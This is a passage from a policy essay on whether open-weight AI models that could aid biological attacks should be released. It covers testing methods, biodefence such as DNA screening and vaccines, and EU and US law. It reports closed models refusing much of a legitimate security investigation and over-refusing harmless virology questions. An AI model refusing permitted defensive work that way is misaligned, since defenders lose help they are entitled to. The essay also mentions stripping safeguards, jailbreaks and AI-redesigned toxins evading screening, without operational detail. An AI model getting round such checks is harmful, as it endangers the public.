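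Independent testers would have to remove a new model's refusals, train it further and measure how far people get with its help on a demanding but harmless task. Other people with similar skills would attempt the same task using the web, the best older open model modified in the same way, or a leading closed model with its safeguards on and jailbreaks allowed. If people got no further with the new model than with the best of these alternatives, publishing it would add little to the present risk, even if it scored high on virology tests. If they got much further, the developer would need a very strong reason to publish it.

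Testers could also track how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology by recording when they match them on unpublished questions, including some with images. To test filtering and modular training, a developer could build a model of Kimi K3's size that lacks the dangerous knowledge, then give several expert teams the weights, a fixed budget and a search tool, and ask them to restore that knowledge. The developer should judge the safeguard by the most successful team's result, because after a real release such a team could publish its restored model for anyone to use.

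## Whether biological defence can keep pace

Publishing an open model that makes biological attacks easier might still be safe enough if defences improved just as quickly. People who favour open release point out that defenders can use AI too, but harm could still rise if AI helps attackers more. To defend publishing a dangerous model, they need to argue that defensive uses of AI, together with measures that don't involve AI, will reduce the harm from biological attacks at least as fast as open models increase it.

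The stronger claim comes down to a product:

harm afterwards ÷ harm before = growth in attacks that today's defences would miss × share of those that better defences would also miss × deaths per attack, as a fraction of today's

Defence keeps pace if the result is 1 or less. In Righetti's example, AI raised expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, a sevenfold increase. His estimate covers AI in general, not just open models. Suppose better defences stopped half of the attacks and saved half of the victims of the rest. Expected deaths would fall by three-quarters, to 3,500 a year, which is still more than the original 2,000. To get back to 2,000, defenders would have to prevent about 86% of the deaths.

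### Patches and vaccines

The industry letter that Microsoft published bases its case for defenders on cybersecurity, and software's history gives this some support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone can download them. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. A company can repeatedly attack a copy of its own software, fix the flaws it finds and send the fixes to every customer.

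The change was painful even in software, where Kapoor and Narayanan recall that fifteen-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. A software fix also protects only the systems on which someone has installed it.

A vaccine takes far longer. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. US regulators authorised a first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of those 11 months, so an AI model that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. Distribution took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI may help more in other ways, such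 as picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, but trials would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

This history lies behind Amodei's comparison with Operation Warp Speed in his reply for Anthropic, where he feared that attackers could move much faster than defenders. He claims only that attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, an August 2025 paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, concludes more firmly that biology already favours the attacker.

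Amodei's comparison has weaknesses too. It compares a hypothetical fast attack with a slow defence that actually happened, and the laboratory trial with beginners suggests that attackers also have a lot of slow physical work to do. Vaccines are among the slowest defences, while masks and isolation can start as soon as someone notices an outbreak. Some vaccines also exist already. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although this would not help against a new disease. New vaccines could also arrive faster than the record of 11 months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat.

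The Belfer Center describes biological risk as increasingly a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risk, though distinct from both. That seems right, because knowledge of how to attack can spread like software, but attackers and defenders still have to make and move physical things.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Testing a model can show how much it would help an attacker, and perhaps a vaccine designer. Someone has to test the defences as well, because testing the model can't show how quickly a factory could make the vaccine or how many people would agree to take it.

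### Checking DNA orders

Most biologists who need synthetic DNA order it from a company, which can refuse the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that companies like his own compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find something worrying, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

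Many companies follow a common protocol, but Gammack calls it "largely an honor system". A company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order.

AI can also help someone get past screening. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but might still work. Screening programs missed many of these toxins until the software makers patched the programs. According to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a second-hand summary, more than 75% escaped detection before the patch, and the programs caught about 97% afterwards. The figures may not cover the same programs or toxins, so the true improvement could be smaller. The researchers worked only on computers, and nobody knows how many of the redesigned toxins would have been poisonous.

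Screening is one part of biological defence that does resemble cybersecurity, because a company can install better software without waiting for a clinical trial. The remaining 3% still matters. If someone tried 20 designs, each with a 3% chance of escaping detection, at least one would get through about 46% of the time. They would also set off about 19 alarms on average, so the chance of catching them depends heavily on whether companies share alarms and whether anyone follows them up.

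Governments are starting to make screening compulsory. On 5 November 2026, the US government published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

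Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress. Esvelt also welcomes the policy but points out that it covers only researchers with federal money, and that an attacker might split a dangerous order among several suppliers. The policy will hinder an amateur working at home without federal money only if suppliers start screening all their customers, as Esvelt hopes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that biologists can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch, and that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back old machines but doesn't require them to. The government hasn't given the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, enough money for the job.

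Congress could extend the screening requirement to everyone, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, but Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that full negotiations had not begun by mid-2026. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) suggests that American rules might spread abroad anyway, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep selling to American customers.

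Mandatory screening will still miss some threats if it relies on lists of known ones. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. The US government planned to require companies, from 13 October 2026, to look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences. Eleven days before that date, it still hadn't issued the guidance they needed, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

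*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a tamper-evident design record to each biological sequence. The technology exists, but nobody yet runs the shared system these records would need, and few institutions have the staff to review them. An attacker could leave the record out, so the records would help most if suppliers looked more closely at orders that arrived without one.

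### Noticing an outbreak

If an attacker gets past screening, the next chance to limit the harm comes when people fall ill. Hospitals can report unusual cases, and laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. If infections double every week, health authorities who notice the outbreak three weeks sooner face one-eighth as many infections, which may determine whether they can trace and isolate everyone infected.

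CGSR (2026), in a workshop summary from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concludes that the technologies for a strong biological defence are "largely available", but that nobody has combined them into a working system. It expects AI to help with detection and with identifying who carried out an attack. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) uses COVID-19 as a test of existing monitoring and aims to identify where that monitoring failed. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that attackers could now design threats to evade systems built to find natural diseases. That is a reason to look for any unfamiliar organism that is spreading, not just those on a list.

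Detection saves lives only if somebody acts on it. If a government gets a warning three weeks early but spends those three weeks arguing about it, it responds no sooner than it would have without the warning.

### Drugs, masks and clean air

Some medical defences could be prepared before an attack, without knowing which disease it will involve. These include broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses, and spare vaccine factories. AI may speed up early drug research. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, Axios reports. But such proteins are still far from being medicines that doctors can prescribe.

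Respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) and cleaner indoor air have a different advantage in that they work against airborne diseases nobody has identified yet. In the earlier example, ten people caught a virus and each case led to two more, so 20,470 people had caught it after ten rounds. If respirators and air filters prevented 60% of infections, each case would lead to only 0.8 more, and the total would be about 46. Even if they prevented only 40%, the total would be about 320.

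These figures are invented, and few societies could cut transmission by 60% with masks and filters alone. People take masks off to eat, and filters do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through insects. A government can hand out respirators quickly if it has already bought them, but many governments hadn't bought enough masks before 2020, so their hospitals ran short that year. Improving the air in most schools, offices and homes would probably take years.

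### RAND's nine layers

Since each defence has gaps, RAND (2026) recommends combining them. Its August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, proposes nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones.
- One expands the screening of customers and of the biological materials they buy.
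- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, identifying the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (Guerra, 2026) describes a strategy for disasters at least ten times as large as COVID-19. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, while the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

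RAND expects the layers of defence to affect attackers differently. Blocking access to materials or information might stop a lone amateur. A state can get around such barriers, but may hold back if it expects others to identify it and contain the outbreak. By sharing warning signs, AI developers and DNA suppliers could catch someone who tries several models and suppliers without doing enough with any one of them to cause concern. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that this requires a central system for pooling information, which no company or agency can provide by itself.

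Open release weakens some of these layers and leaves others intact. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer can remove its refusals, and nobody can monitor how he uses it. But he may still need to order DNA, and respirators protect people from his virus just as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that restrictions on models stop 50% of attacks, DNA screening stops 60% of the rest, and monitoring stops 40% of those that remain. A rapid response then halves the deaths. Together the four layers let through 6% of the harm. Without the restrictions and monitoring, the other two let through 20%, more than three times as much. To make up the difference, screening would have to stop about 75% of attacks and the response would have to prevent about 75% of deaths from the rest.

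RAND warns that some of its proposed measures will take years to build, and that several work poorly if the United States acts alone. It therefore wants governments to invest before the danger is undeniable.

### The time between closed and open

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who gets a capability becomes harder as more developers can build it. It recommends also reducing the harm the capability does once it has spread. Kapoor and Narayanan call this resilience. They want governments to screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps, instead of relying on restrictions that would gain "at most a few months".

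Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the restrictions would not last, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. Being able to help a beginner make a known virus is one such level, so a rule that keeps this ability from spreading has to cover more people and cheaper computers every year. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

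Toner suggests using the gap between closed and open models as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Suppose again that a closed model first gives serious help with a biological weapon in January 2027, and that an open model of equal ability arrives four months later, in May. The times below for respirators, software, detection and ventilation are rough guesses.

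| Defence | Time needed | Ready by May 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out respirators already in store | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Repairing screening software | Weeks or months | Probably, at companies that screen |
| The US screening policy of November 2026 | 340 days, ending in October 2027 | No, about five months late |
| A vaccine for a known virus, begun in January at COVID-19's pace | 11 months to authorisation, then more to vaccinate people | No, at least seven months late |
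| A new national detection network | Probably years | No |
| Better ventilation in most buildings | Years | No |

Four months is enough to use defences that already exist, but not to build most of the missing ones. The American screening policy would be late even though it began two months before the closed model appeared. A vaccine that took 100 days could be ready in April, but only if the authorities had guessed which virus an attacker would choose.

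Governments could start earlier if they saw the danger coming:

time to prepare = warning before the closed model has the ability + lag until an open equal − time lost before anyone acts

A year's warning would extend the four months to 16, long enough for the screening policy and for a vaccine developed as quickly as those for COVID-19. Better forecasting could give defenders more time than any plausible delay in open release. Toner favours both. She argues against permanent restrictions, but supports keeping the newest models private for a while and releasing open equivalents months or years later. She also accepts that if AI improves very fast, the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

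Toner thought the buffer had already begun for beginners making known viruses, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such beginners meaningful help. The later laboratory trial found no significant effect, so it is unclear whether she was right. But a government that waits for a trial to settle the question may use up most of the buffer.

Kapoor and Narayanan provide the best reason to doubt that resilience will keep pace. They admit that governments have done little to build it, because it takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a few companies takes a single order. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. Perhaps they should, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model next month has to consider the defences that already exist. On present evidence, AI helps defenders, but there is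 little reason to believe that biological defence would keep pace with open models that gave beginners serious help.

### Do defenders need the weights?

The best evidence that defenders need open weights comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. After Anthropic's closed models refused to help with much of the investigation, as Fortune (2026) reports, Hugging Face ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), no stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company. The disclosure advises other defenders to have a capable model ready before they need one.

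Biological defenders could face similar problems. A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to an AI company, and a laboratory studying an outbreak may ask questions that filters block. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76% of the harmless questions in SecureBio's test. Managed access might also exclude scientists in poor countries or in countries whose governments the developer distrusts, even though an epidemic could start there. Open weights would let them work without asking anyone's permission.

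The alternative is managed access, in which a developer or a public body checks people's identities before giving them a model with fewer restrictions. In her interview with RAND, Guerra points to human genome data, which approved researchers can use under rules that protect privacy. The case for doing the same with dangerous biological models is strong. Most people who design vaccines or monitor outbreaks work for institutions that the developer or public body can check, and they usually have time to apply before an emergency. Managed access would let them use the model without releasing it to everyone.

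Hugging Face's experience doesn't show otherwise, because its staff needed help with hacking, not virology, and an open model with the dangerous biology left out might have served them just as well. Hugging Face says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode does show that managed access has to work before an emergency begins. Otherwise, a vaccine team could lose six weeks of an outbreak waiting for approval.

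Some defenders would still lose out. Developers could help them by installing a restricted model on a trusted hospital's own computers. This would keep patients' data private, but every copy would add to the risk of the model leaking. For most other defensive work, such as sorting reports of illness or planning deliveries of masks, an open model with little knowledge of pathogens should be good enough. Defenders' need for open weights is therefore a good argument for capable open models, but a weak one for publishing a model that gives beginners serious help with a virus.

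### How to tell who is ahead

In May 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena brought together 15 experts to turn proposed defences into practical plans with measures of success, as RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes. Several measurements would help to show whether defence is keeping up:

- How often can authorised testers buy a harmless stand-in for a dangerous sequence? They should try many suppliers, including foreign ones, and use the latest AI models to disguise the order. An average across suppliers would be misleading, because an attacker needs only the weakest.
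- How many people would catch a new disease before the authorities noticed? Exercises with simulated outbreaks could give a rough answer.
- How long does it take to get from a new virus's genome to an authorised vaccine, and then to protect most people, including those in poor countries?
- What share of nurses, power-station staff and other essential workers could have a respirator within a week?
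- How many months pass between the first credible warning of a dangerous ability and the release of an open model that has it?

Researchers would then need to compare the results with trials of what people can do using the newest open models. Suppose those models doubled the number of beginners who could complete the laboratory work, while the share of test DNA orders that got through fell from 30% to 10%. If nothing else changed, successful attacks would fall by a third, and defence would have more than kept pace. If the share fell only to 20%, successful attacks would rise by a third. Both results would apply only to attackers who have to order DNA, so a government would also need to know how many could avoid ordering it.

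## What the law can require of a developer after release

The law can regulate a developer's decision to publish model weights, impose some duties on the developer afterwards, and decide who pays if someone is hurt, but no court can make the developer retrieve the weights from other people's computers. The European Union regulates the decision to publish most heavily. American state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they have done. No American court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open model owes anything to the victims of an attack.

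### Europe's exemption and where it stops

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four basic duties for developers: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

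The Act waives the first two duties for open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

The EU AI Act's exemption for openly released models doesn't cover models with systemic risk. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the definition of systemic risk, which covers risks to public health, safety and society that come from the most capable models and can spread widely. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A recital on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that the exemption is from transparency rules. This makes sense because publishing a model already makes it more transparent,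 but publication doesn't make a dangerous model safer, so it doesn't justify waiving the safety rules.

At least some leading Chinese models are probably subject to the stricter rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four more duties:

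- It has to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a misuser might.
- It has to assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It has to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It has to protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The developer also has to notify the European Commission, whose *General FAQ* confirms that this applies to open-source models too. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the exemption. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendment to Article 53.

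The EU already imposes lasting duties on developers. Their safety duties still apply when they release a model openly, and they must continue to report incidents after the weights are public.

Developers who sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, must always assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CSET explains that if a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess it until it is acceptable. Safeguards must withstand attempts to train them away, and developers must take their release plans into account. On a strict reading, a developer could not openly release a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon if its only safeguard was trained refusals, because those are easy to remove.

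The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires less of developers after release than before it. It recognises "the importance of continuously assessing" whether safeguards work, but a developer can do little about copies it can't see. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the Code therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model. The duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them, since anyone can then download them.

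Incident reporting has no such end date. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists deaths, severe harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure among the incidents that companies must report. Under the Code, a developer must report a death within ten days of learning that its model may have been involved. A developer with no access to users' conversations may learn this only from the police or a newspaper.

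According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the EU AI Act. One such model is the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024 after a training run of almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta can still write the required documents and assess the model's risks, but if it found a serious risk, it couldn't add a safeguard to the copies people already have.

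The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, that would mean taking down the official copy and perhaps asking hosts to remove theirs. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies only to companies that turn over more than €500 million a year.

These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify models. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with $30 million of computing power, the threshold would be about $10 million. Casper thinks removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, so the person who does the most to make a model dangerous may have no duties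 under this rule.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 was the most complete American attempt to deal with altered copies of AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train.

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care before release to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would have banned release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. It also applied a version of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could easily get elsewhere.

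The developer was also responsible for "derivatives", which included exact copies and most modified versions of the model. If someone else retrained the model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, they became responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer had to consider before release what others might do to its model. This rule was stricter than European law on cheap modifications, and it put the duty on the only party that could still keep the weights private.

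The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Supporters of open source feared that this duty, as written in early drafts, would make open release impossible. The final bill limited it to the original model and any copies the developer still controlled. A developer could still have broken the law by carelessly publishing a dangerous model.

Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection has grown stronger because small groups can now cheaply improve large open models. But it was more a reason to change which models the bill covered than to drop its rules on derivatives.

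### What American law requires now

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model.

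New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped from the final version.

| Law | Status | Training threshold | Does open release change the duty? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
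| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | 10²⁵ operations | No, except that the duty to prevent theft ends | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No, but shutdown covered only copies the developer controlled | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | No | $1 million per violation |
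| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, but their threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may matter more than an exemption would. Using Epoch AI's estimates, ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached that threshold. Kimi K3 therefore appears to fall outside both state laws, regardless of its capabilities in virology.

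The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer that skipped a $5 million test included in its published plan would be fined at most $1 million for that violation, though bad publicity might cost it more. It is also unclear whether a developer must report an incident involving a copy that a stranger had retrained. SB 1047 would have been clearer on this point.

Federal law adds little so far. In July 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights but to watch for evidence of danger and be ready to act on it. That advice was sensible for the models of 2024, but monitoring only helps if someone decides in advance what evidence would justify action, and no federal rule specifies that evidence for open models. The executive order that requested NTIA's advice also imposed reporting duties on developers, but President Trump revoked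 the order in January 2025. The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 does not cover open models.

Two bills from the summer of 2026 would change some of this. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the FRONTIER Act as a national version of the California and New York laws with an emergency shutdown power added. It would permanently override such state laws, including Illinois's SB 315. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut off their models on request, but only models running on servers, so it would not cover open weights. This exemption is realistic about what a developer can do, but a company could avoid the duty by publishing its weights.

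MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that Congress should require developers to assess risks. He says they should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights, which he calls a "separate business decision."

### When a victim sues

Even if no AI law applies, someone hurt in an attack could sue the developer for negligence. The victim would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury.

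People generally owe a duty of reasonable care when their own actions create a risk of physical harm. American judges often explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent:

burden of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the loss

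Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model adds a 0.4% chance of a chemical attack that does $1 billion of harm. With proper testing, the developer would find and fix most of the problem, cutting the added chance to 0.1%. Withholding the model would remove the added risk but cost users and the developer $200 million.

| Precaution | Burden | Fall in probability | Expected loss prevented | Careless to skip it? |
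|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model and fix what the tests find | $2 million | 0.3 points | $3 million | Yes |
| Withhold the model | $200 million | 0.4 points | $4 million | No |
| Test it when an equally capable open model is already available | $2 million | 0.02 points | $0.2 million | No |

In this example the developer may publish, but only after testing. For an epidemic that would do $100 billion of harm, publishing would be careless if release raised the chance of one by more than 0.2 percentage points. The last row shows how replaceability could help a defendant in court, though a jury might still fault a company that skipped its tests because another company had already published something dangerous.

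Courts rarely have such neat figures. Forecasts of a major epidemic differ so widely that each side in a trial could find a respectable expert to support its case.

Showing that misuse was foreseeable is easier than showing that it was probable. The legal test is what a reasonable developer would have known, and several companies have published reports on how people might misuse their models, so a developer can hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

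The attacker's crime is a bigger obstacle. Courts have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation and so relieves whoever made the crime easier of liability. People injured in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because the company had no good reason to expect such a crime.

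Someone else's crime can excuse a careless defendant, but not if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought that a crash after a hijacking was one of the dangers that security checks and strong cockpit doors were supposed to prevent. By the same reasoning, if the point of testing a model is to keep it from helping terrorists, a developer that skips the tests shouldn't escape liability just because the person the model helped was a terrorist. Whether a court reasoned this way would probably depend on how specific the warnings were and how much the model helped.

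The victim would also have to prove that the attacker used this model and wouldn't have succeeded without it, which would be difficult. New European rules on defective products may help a little. From December 2026, they treat software as a product, and a third party's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect. They exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers is acting commercially.

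### Publishing instructions for murder

The closest American precedent on published instructions is a lawsuit over *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that Paladin Press published in 1983. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, and the victims' families sued the publisher.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the right to free speech didn't block a claim that Paladin had aided and abetted murders by publishing a book. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

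Publishing dangerous instructions does not by itself make someone liable. For the purposes of that ruling, Paladin had conceded that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. The court warned that the right to free speech might well protect a publisher who merely foresaw that someone could misuse its information. A federal criminal law on teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction likewise requires intent, or knowledge that a particular person plans a violent crime.

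Moonshot and OpenAI don't intend to help terrorists, so *Rice* would do little to help victims sue them. It is more relevant to someone who strips the safeguards from a capable model and advertises the result to people who want to build weapons. An ordinary developer's liability would have to rest on negligence, and if weights count as speech, constitutional protection is strongest against negligence claims.

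### Are weights speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If a model's weights count as speech, requiring a developer to pass a test before publishing them would be a prior restraint.

The government has occasionally persuaded a court to block publication. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb because he thought a wrong decision in the magazine's favour might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. The case suggests that a judge may accept a restraint when the possible harm is enormous, but no higher court reviewed the decision. It also shows that a restraint quickly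 becomes pointless when someone else publishes similar information.

*Bernstein v. United States* is more favourable to developers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the program's source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The panel objected that the licensing system gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no proper review by a court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the full court never ruled, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

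Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly work as instructions to a machine, because a person can read source code but can't read a trillion weights and learn what the developer thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

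An essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of "pure speech" and would apply the strictest constitutional test to laws about them. Developers do make these models from human writing, and the models produce more writing. But another Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, points out that a chatbot can give an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer shares, so it is hard to say who is speaking to whom. The second essay accepts that some laws about model weights could still be unconstitutional.

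The view that weights are mainly functional seems stronger, at least when a law targets what a model enables people to do. A law against models that explain how to make a nerve agent would be easier to defend than one against models that criticise the government. Even if courts accept that weights have some expressive value, they could still uphold a narrow rule with a strong safety purpose.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the constitutional question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This is good advice because such protections would help the law survive in court and make it harder for officials to use safety as an excuse to block models they dislike. The law could name the dangerous abilities it covers, limit testing to 30 days, and require the government to prove its case to a judge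 if it wanted to stop a release.

### Export controls before and after publication

Governments have long used export controls to restrict weapons technology. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints".

The United States briefly had a general export control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the January 2025 rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to a single foreign company, but not to publish them.

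The government never enforced that rule, and a new one formally abolished it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule drops the control on weights and instead restricts advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Computing power is one thing a government can still restrict after a model is published, since the developer needs it to train the next model and most users of a large model have to rent it.

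The government can also act much faster against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says the letter relied on powers over emerging technology and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Anthropic couldn't tell quickly which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

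It isn't clear that this was lawful. One doubt, raised in the Harvard Law Review, is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets a reply. Sending someone the weights looks much more like an export, so the government might have a better case if it used a similar letter to stop an open release. But a secret letter with no deadline and little chance of court review has most of the faults the judges criticised in *Bernstein*.

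American export rules generally don't apply to information once it is published. But the Commerce Department still controls some files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even if they are already online. Congress or the department could try a similar rule for dangerous model weights. That might keep American websites from hosting them, but it wouldn't affect copies in other countries.

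A model's answers raise a separate problem. Just Security argues that leading models can probably produce technical information that weapons-export rules already control. Those rules assume that one known party sends a fixed document to another. With an open model, the developer sends no document and never learns who asked for the information.

### A developer in China

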